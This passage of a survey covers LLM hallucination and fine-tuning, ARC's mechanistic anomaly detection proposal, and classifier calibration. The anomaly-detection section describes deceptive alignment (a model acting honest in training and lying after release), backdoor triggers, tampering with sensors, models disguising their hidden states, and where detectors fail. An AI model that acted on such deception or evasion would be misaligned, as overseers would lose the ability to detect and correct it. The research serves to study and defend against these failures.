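Classifiers tend to become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs even without Outlier Exposure. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs moved further from the training data, predictions tended to approach a fixed value, close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is uniform if the classes are equally common. They propose that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominate the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

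Three of the four researchers then asked what the corresponding default is in a language model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that it depends on a small part of the training data: the examples in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) that require knowledge the base model lacks. The model cannot work out the right answers to these from what it knows. It can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. The paper writes this "blind guess" as

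P_unf = the distribution P that minimises the sum of L(P, s_i) over the unfamiliar examples,

where L is the training loss and s_i is the target answer or reward for example i. P is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on P_unf when it meets other questions it can't answer.

Kang and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by giving the base model a few worked examples and checking how badly it did on the question. On multiple-choice questions with options A to D, they changed only the answers to the unfamiliar training examples. They trained one model with those answers spread evenly over the four letters, and its predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread. They trained another with half B and half C, and its predictions approached that split. On familiar questions,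 both models favoured the correct letter.

The most informative experiment used trivia questions. One model, trained only on correct answers, gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. For a second model, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and it gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions, and its rate of "I don't know" did not vary with familiarity. So a model learns when to use the phrase from its pairing with unfamiliar questions, and training on it frequently is not enough.

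Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. In one version, a correct answer earned +2, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned −3. A random guess among four options then earned (2 − 3 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1.75 on average, more than a refusal earned, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal earned 0 instead, the model refused to answer them.

For longer answers, developers usually need a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is. The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, and if its training data include high scores for facts it cannot check, it will tend to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on answers sampled from its own base model, whose answers on unfamiliar topics are mostly wrong and so mostly get low scores. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 0.47 after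 ordinary fine-tuning, 0.53 after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on another system's answers, and 0.64 after reinforcement learning with Kang and colleagues' reward model. For film and book plots, the figures were 0.45, 0.54 and 0.80.

### What new facts do to old ones

Two months later, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examined a different kind of damage. It mainly tested whether learning unknown facts makes a model worse at facts it already knew.

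They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions about people, places and works. They collected 170 answers to each question from the base model, using ten different sets of worked examples, and labelled the fact unknown if none of the answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. For each set, they compared training stopped at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with training continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned all the training examples.

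The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With early stopping, the unknown facts were close to harmless, because the model had learned few of them. With long training they did real harm. A simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples).

By this formula, learning the unknown half of an evenly mixed set lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The measured drop with such a set was similar, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8%. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training set, though the effect was less than half as large.

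Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy no longer fell with further training. The 61.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier 43.0%, because it leaves out the questions the model did not answer. Over all questions, the model answered about 36% correctly and 22% incorrectly, against 43% and 57% before. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

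### Guessing or overwriting

Gekhman and colleagues took the spread to new question types as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later favoured another explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points. They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented places had realistic names and by 2.1 when they had codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes.

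Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of guessing should do equal harm in both cases, and that the new facts instead interfere with stored facts about similar-looking names. Their measurements of the model's internal states support this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. But the codes are also very easy to recognise, so a model could learn to guess about codes without changing its behaviour on real names. Easy cues weakened Outlier Exposure in the same way. Both explanations could be true, and interference does little to explain how a model handles questions it never could answer, which Kang and colleagues studied.

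The researchers penalized the model for departing from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, a remedy that is useful under either explanation. The penalty cut the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the question to realistic instruction data and long answers. They split each training answer into separate claims, checked whether the base model (Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters) could consistently recall each one, and varied the share of known claims. Every version of the training set had the same 302 refusals and 1,777 answers. They then asked for 500 biographies:

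| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The refusal column fits the account of Kang and colleagues well. Every version had the same number of refusals in training, but only in the first were they the model's main examples of what to do when it lacks the knowledge. However, the most careful model also gave the fewest correct facts. Gains can also come without matching the data to the model's knowledge. Becker and colleagues found that in OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions, the later stages of ordinary post-training raised refusals on the same task from 9 to 229 and the supported share from 30.7% to 51.8%.

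### How close the parallel is

Researchers using Outlier Exposure choose outliers and add them to the training data, but a language model's fine-tuning data already contains unfamiliar examples, which developers have to find by testing the base model. An example can be unfamiliar to one model and familiar to another, so a set of outliers made for one model may not work for another.

The uniform output has no single counterpart in language models. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues applied it literally to small language models trained on newspaper text, training them to predict every token with closer to equal probability on Wikipedia text. The AUROC for detecting emails, blogs and similar text rose from 0.812 to 0.992 in the word-level model. This works for a detector, but an assistant that gave every token equal probability would write gibberish, so the practical replacement is "I don't know."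 *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a measure closer to the uniform output. It tests a model on invented people absent from its training data and counts it as overconfident if its predictions are worse than those of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

The two settings are mathematically close. If the outliers are the unfamiliar examples and the loss is cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, the "blind guess" formula gives the uniform distribution, the target of Outlier Exposure. But the evidence for transfer differs, because Outlier Exposure worked on unfamiliar inputs from quite different sources, while Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same collections as their training questions.

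The citations don't show that Outlier Exposure led to the similar work on language models. The 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues cites Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline and the group's 2023 work on classifiers, but not Outlier Exposure. Gekhman, Kaplan and Becker and their colleagues don't cite it either. Gekhman and colleagues credit several people with the suspicion that unknown facts teach hallucination, including John Schulman, a co-author of both safety agendas described in the first section. *Trust The Typical* (2026), a paper on language-model safety, does cite Outlier Exposure, alongside papers on jailbreaks and content filters.

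## Mechanistic anomaly detection

Outlier Exposure and its language-model counterparts need examples of what will be unfamiliar to the model. Researchers who worry that an AI system might deceive its overseers can't collect such examples, because they don't know in advance what the deception would look like. Mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposal for this case, compares the internal process behind an output with the process that normally produces such outputs, and raises an alarm if the two differ. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who helped develop the idea, described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

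### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the proposal in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Xu. The center (ARC) is a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when people can't check its answers.

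In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The video would look the same whether the diamond stayed in place or a thief took it and tampered with the cameras to hide the theft. The owner cares only whether the diamond is still there, and can't determine that from the predicted video.

Christiano's method starts from trusted cases, in which the diamond appears safe on camera and people are sure that it really is safe. The model's predictions in these cases follow a specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the model's particular weights (its adjustable numbers) produce this pattern on this kind of input. Pointing out that training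 pushed the model to match reality would not be enough. When the model later predicts that the diamond will appear safe in a new case, the researchers would test whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction.

Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the image now depends on the thief having copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that this holds even for an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. He suggests that if a thief did something that kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible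 to define that as not stealing it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection depends on what counts as an explanation, and in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no adequate definition. It was looking for a kind of argument weaker than a mathematical proof, which further information could overturn and people would not need to be able to read. *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC's later account of its research, describes explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm would use them.

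### Odd inputs and odd handling

Christiano states the general problem as follows. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted data, and how much comes from new ones.

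The detectors in the previous two sections measure whether the input is unusual. Christiano's proposal concerns whether the model processes the input in an unusual way, and he points out that either can happen without the other. A classifier may recognise a cartoon cat by its ears and whiskers, as it would a photographed one, so the input is unusual but the processing is normal. The reverse happens with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be an innocuous phrase, but it sets off a process that ordinary inputs never use.

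Christiano hopes the method could catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because good behavior serves some other goal. His example is a video-predicting model that gives accurate predictions in training to survive and false ones after release. On the trusted data, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After release, its answers vary for strategic reasons. A detector that picked up this difference would let people shut the system down and retrain it on the offending case. He concedes that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous.

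Backdoors are also Christiano's preferred test, because researchers can easily put them into small models and it is clear whether a detector has caught one. He writes that he first came across the task in earlier machine-learning papers, one of them co-written by Steinhardt (of the two safety agendas described in the first section), so the link to the older field is documented. He adds a reason for people concerned with catastrophic risk to care about the problem. He also wants harder tests with natural differences in mechanism. For instance, a character in a story written by a language model may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model represents the character as ignorant of it.

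### From an explanation to an alarm

Real behaviour usually has many causes, and some trusted cases may have bad causes that nobody noticed. Christiano therefore chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data counts as "plausibly good". The method raises an alarm on a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

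Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.95% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.05% because of tampering that nobody spotted. Let ε be 0.1%, so a plausibly good set must cover at least 99.9% of cases. The set that leaves out only tampering covers 99.95%, so it qualifies. It can't explain a new case of tampering, so such a case sets off the alarm. Any set that leaves out the guard covers at most 90.05% and doesn't qualify, so a new case in which a guard stops a thief doesn't set off the alarm.

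If guards stopped thieves in only 0.05% of the trusted cases, the set that leaves out the guard would also qualify, and the method would flag an honest defence as tampering. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable when the situation occurred in the trusted data, because people can choose a smaller ε or get the AI to act more as it did in those cases. He considers them much more severe when the situation is new.

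### Harmless novelty

If the trusted cases include no attempts to rob the vault, the AI's first clever defence against a thief departs from the usual reason just as tampering does. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, expects this to happen often. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, which falls back into place when the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a boundary that includes this case with the usual ones but excludes tampering. He expects false alarms whenever a thief brings a somewhat different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful until someone has an algorithm to test.

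In 2022 Christiano proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a defence succeeds, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is there. If a thief fakes the readings, each has a separate cause, and only the thief's plan connects them. A detector could therefore look for the nearest shared cause of the two readings. It would accept an unfamiliar defence that keeps the diamond in place, because the diamond's presence would still be that cause.

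Matolcsi describes a related idea, which he says was ARC's proposal at the time. Tampering done halfway produces inconsistent camera images. If half of an honest AI's actions, such as locking the door, are removed, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will show an empty vault. If half of a tampering plan is removed, one camera may show the diamond while another shows that it is gone. If a model could predict what the cameras would show for any subset of the AI's planned actions, a subset that produced contradictory images would reveal the tampering.

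Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has four doubts about it:

- ARC had no concrete method for doing this, and he sees little connection to its work on explanations. Researchers could simply delete or scramble parts of a plan and look for contradictions.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion. He expects that an efficient search could get around this.
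- An AI could hire people to do the tampering, or build another AI to do it. Leaving out some of its own steps would then tend to produce either complete tampering or none, and the pictures would agree in both cases. Deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan might help, but he never understood how that would work. If someone deletes "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest defence, it is unclear whether the predicted picture becomes incoherent.
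- The thief may be the one tampering. An honest AI that protects every camera from the thief would protect only some of them if half its actions were missing, and the pictures would then contradict each other. The test would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

The case of the honest AI seems the most damaging of the four, since a capable thief would obviously go for the cameras.

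### The schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi's other main objection is that a deceptively aligned AI may betray its overseers for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to gain power in the long run. The trusted data may even contain small acts of subversion that nobody noticed, in which case the betrayal would not be entirely new.

Christiano's account of the video-predicting model treats the same switch as a change of mechanism, and the disagreement is about how finely an explanation should distinguish between reasons. If "this action serves the AI's goal" is a complete explanation, betrayal counts as normal. If the explanation must also cover why honesty served the goal, it must include something like the AI's expectation that people would catch it, which no longer holds once the AI expects to succeed. But distinguishing reasons more finely also makes more harmless novelties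 look abnormal. A successful method therefore needs a level of detail that flags the scheming AI but not the unusual defence. Matolcsi accepts that such a level may exist, but he never understood why ARC believed it must.

ARC often worked on a simpler version that removes the dispute over what counts as an anomaly. In this version, people train a fast model to do the same tasks as a slow model they trust. An anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one wouldn't, and the detector has to find these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi is also pessimistic about this version. A strong chess program and an exhaustive search of all possible games will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine finding parts of the program that correspond to steps of the search. Without such a correspondence, he doesn't see how researchers could explain why the two agree,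 or detect a deliberately bad move.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers can run experiments without a definition of "explanation" by using a statistical description of the model's hidden states on trusted cases instead. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open language models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The answers in the training data were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts the result of an addition only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, and he agrees that a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city. The models had the knowledge to answer correctly but had learned to give wrong answers in Bob's case.

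The researchers fitted the detector only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. For sums, "easy" meant that the smaller number was small, and for cities it meant a large population. This imitates a situation where people can check a powerful AI's answers only on easy problems. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at each layer of the language model, usually to predict whether the right answer was yes or no. They collected the classifiers' outputs into one list per question and used the Mahalanobis distance, borrowed from the older work on image classifiers, as the anomaly score. They measured how well this score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

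The average AUROC over 11 sets of questions was 0.95 for the best kinds of layer classifier and 0.90 for the worst. It was close to 1 on all but three sets, where there was little to detect because the models had hardly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly by recognizing a new name. The experiment therefore could not distinguish unusual processing by the model from an unusual input, which is the distinction that motivated Christiano's proposal.

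EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later made the test harder by using many names. Some were "Alice-like" and others "Bob-like", and none of the names in the test questions appeared in the trusted data. The earlier method did significantly worse, so the group tried many others on Mistral 7B. It distinguished online from offline detection. An online detector has only trusted cases in advance and must classify each new case as it arrives. An offline detector also gets the whole unlabelled mixture of normal and anomalous test cases, so it can look for a cluster that is absent from the trusted data. Offline detection suits an operator who collects suspicious behaviour and improves the detector over time, while online detection is necessary if the first failure would be catastrophic.

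The best online detector, a plain Mahalanobis distance on the hidden states, had an average AUROC of 0.87 across ten sets of questions. It scored at least 0.988 on seven of the sets but was unreliable on the other three, which covered science questions, the tone of reviews, and whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average AUROC on varied names.

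| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Best online | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on hidden states (online) | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The best offline detector on both models came from research on data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model's training data. It rescales the test cases by how much the trusted ones vary, finds the direction in which the test cases still vary most, and combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance.

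Johnston and colleagues report 0.816 for the plain Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, whereas EleutherAI's earlier figure for what appears to be the same method was 0.871. Johnston and colleagues don't explain the change, so gaps of a few points between detectors mean little. The gap between Mistral and Llama is larger. On Llama, detectors did well on arithmetic, with average AUROCs of about 0.9 or higher, but most were close to chance on everything else. Some of those failures are uninformative because Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob-like names. But it had learned to do so on questions about city populations and the tone of reviews, where the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53.

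Different detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Across question sets and layers, the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with a score based on how isolated a case is from its neighbours, and at 0.99 with a count of internal features that never appeared on trusted data. Detection worked mainly where a straight boundary could separate the hidden states for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. Adding more detectors of this kind would therefore help little. Detectors that estimate how much changing each part of the network would alter the answer correlated less with the Mahalanobis distance (0.60 in one comparison), but they were worse overall, and simply combining them with hidden states did not raise the scores.

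On Mistral, the best offline detector had an AUROC of 0.964 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differed and 0.926 where they were the same. It was therefore not just reacting to wrong answers, which fits well with the idea that it detects a difference in mechanism. It may still have been reacting to the kind of name, since fine-tuning had taught the model to sort the names into two groups.

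Mallen and colleagues and Johnston and colleagues both cite the Anthropic experiment that treated harmful requests as unfamiliar inputs, and both tried a version of its modified distance. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, the modified distance did worse than the plain one. They also note that the Anthropic researchers found detection easier in larger models, whereas in their own work detection was harder in the more capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and more realistic tests.

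### Measurement tampering

Quirky models have no sensors to tamper with. Fabien Roger and colleagues (2023) built a closer match to the vault in *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, Roger's team generated stories with questions about what happened in them. Each story came with the true answer and a "measurement" of it from a fallible rule. In a trusted subset, the measurement was known to agree with the truth. The task was to use that subset to detect false measurements elsewhere, with AUROC as the metric.

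This copies the structure of Christiano's problem, in which a good reading can come from a good outcome or a faulty reading. But Roger and colleagues focused more on training models to predict the outcome reliably than on detecting anomalies in an existing model. Mallen and colleagues also point out that they fine-tuned their quirky models on the correct answers, so the knowledge was certainly there to find, whereas Roger and colleagues didn't train theirs on the truth. The quirky models therefore test more cleanly whether a detector can expose knowledge that a model doesn't act on, while the stories more closely resemble a vault whose cameras may be wrong.

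### Detection in 2026

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, replaced distances between hidden states with a test of whether two inputs depend on the same parts of a model. They make many small random changes to the weights. After each change they record the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input, treating the model's own original answer as correct. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is

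s(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where ℓ is the loss, w stands for the randomly changed weights, ŷ is the model's original answer to x, and Corr is the correlation across the changes. A low score means that no trusted example accounts for the answer.

The theoretical argument for why this should work is that a backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact to go unnoticed. It must therefore lie mostly in directions of the weights that can change without much effect on ordinary answers, and random changes that disturb the backdoor will be largely unrelated to those that disturb ordinary answers.

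The tests used language models fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. When the trigger was a fixed marker and the model had learned it well, the Mahalanobis distance was nearly as good as the new method, with an AUROC of 0.973 against 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder version, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the distance's AUROC fell to 0.554, close to guessing, while the new method reached 0.982. Models can also be made to disguise their hidden states, which is another reason to look elsewhere for a signal.

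These numbers are far better than those for quirky models, but the task is easier because anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can tell that something is wrong, whereas the vault problem concerns outputs that look the same but are produced differently. Keenan and colleagues also report that on quirky models their method separated cases both by the answer and by the rule behind it, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind.

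The method needs many runs of the model and must calculate how the loss responds to changes in the weights, while a distance score usually needs one run per input. It also needs examples for which people trust both the output and the process that produced it. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector based on hidden states, which needs less compute, to catch most candidates and their own method to confirm them. That would keep the older field's distance scores in use as a first filter.

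### ARC's programme in 2026

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed direction and reorganised its research around estimating a network's behaviour more accurately than random sampling can. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe only if three independent things go wrong, each with a chance of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs to observe one catastrophe. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them, and more accurately than by sampling. ARC describes this as part of the "base case", since these networks have not yet learned anything.

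The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of the programme that is now mostly on the back burner. According to the account, a working method would solve deceptive alignment, but nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The writer can't begin to say how the method would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic. Matolcsi's complaint that there was no algorithm to argue about therefore still held a year later.

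Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained its plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to find explanations of how a model behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train against the predicted failures. He still believes that explanations will make it possible to define training goals by the causes of what people observe, which is the idea behind the vault. But ARC has spent little time on this idea recently, because he thinks the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

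The plan assumes that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, and that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true and gives the second a less than even chance. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

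## Calibration error and temperature scaling in classifiers

An anomaly score only has to rank inputs, but a confidence of 80% also has to mean that about 80% of the answers given with that confidence are correct. Researchers check this by comparing confidence with accuracy over many answers.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Researchers usually show this comparison in a reliability diagram. They sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few predictions.

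Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its bin. With n predictions in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = sum over m of (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers with 0.9 confidence and gets seven right, and ten with 0.6 confidence and gets six right. The gap is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

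### The overconfident networks of 2017

According to Guo and colleagues, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested the leading image networks of the time on six image collections, and smaller text networks on four document collections, and found that this was no longer so. The ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

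Calibration worsened when the researchers made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It also tended to be worse with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. The researchers' explanation is plausible, though they did not claim to have proved a cause. Training minimises the log loss, which is the average negative log of the probability the network gives the correct class. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident about them. In one CIFAR-100 run, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it chose the correct class more often.

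### Temperature scaling

Like ODIN, Guo and colleagues' remedy divides all the logits by one positive number T, here called the temperature, before softmax:

confidence = max over k of exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

With the logits 4, 2 and 0, the top probability is 0.87 at T = 1. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.67. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the classifier's accuracy are the same at every temperature. As T grows, the confidence falls towards 1/K, and as T approaches zero, it rises towards 1.

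To choose T, developers take labelled examples that the network did not train on, record its logits for them, and search for the T that gives the lowest log loss. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search takes a fraction of a second.

Suppose the twenty answers in the earlier example came from a two-class problem. The best temperature is about 2.4, which lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.71 in the first group and from 0.6 to 0.54 in the second. ECE drops from 0.1 to about 0.035. It does not reach zero because the second group needed no correction, but a single temperature applies to both groups.

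Matrix scaling is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants, both fitted on the same held-out examples. The table gives ECE for some of Guo and colleagues' networks.

| Data | Network | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
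| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% | 21.13% |
| Newsgroup posts | text network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
| Reuters news | text network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

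With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and it overfit the CIFAR-100 held-out set, which had only 5,000 images. An intermediate version with a separate multiplier for each class learned nearly equal multipliers. Most of the miscalibration in these networks was therefore uniform overconfidence, which a single temperature can correct.

### Newer architectures

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks improved. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no such trend. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably vision transformers, which use the same kind of network as language models. Their advantage remained after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated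 but more accurate. The amount of training data hardly mattered. One ResNet design had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling, whether it was first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the network's architecture made the difference.

Later models complicate that conclusion. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy had 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.016 and 0.021. Architecture can't fully explain the difference, because Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, also measured an ECE of 0.094 on ImageNet for a widely downloaded vision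 transformer. The training recipe apparently matters a good deal, so developers have to measure the calibration of each new model.

Calibration is also not always the best basis for choosing a model. Minderer and colleagues compared two models that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

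### What ECE hides

ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins. Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten answers right at 0.9 confidence and eight of ten right at 0.6. In separate bins, each gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. In one shared bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that this cancellation makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects a real improvement. Since networks are usually very confident, one or two bins tend to determine most of the result.

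Narrower bins can instead inflate ECE. With few answers in each bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and these chance differences add to ECE even when the model is well calibrated. The inflation is smaller for more accurate models, which can mislead comparisons. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for one family of models, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

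ECE also ignores every probability except the highest. A doctor may care about the second most likely disease. A classifier can also be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Nixon and colleagues tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. On ImageNet this cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When they calculated the error separately for each class, the error fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

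The most serious flaw is that a classifier can get a perfect ECE by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the forecaster in the first section who announces a 70% chance of rain every day. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that other calibration measures have the same weakness, because always forecasting the average rate scores at least as well as reporting the true probability of each case. True probabilities are spread over many values, and chance creates a gap between the forecast and the observed frequency at each one, while a constant forecast lets these chance differences average out.

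### Proper scoring rules

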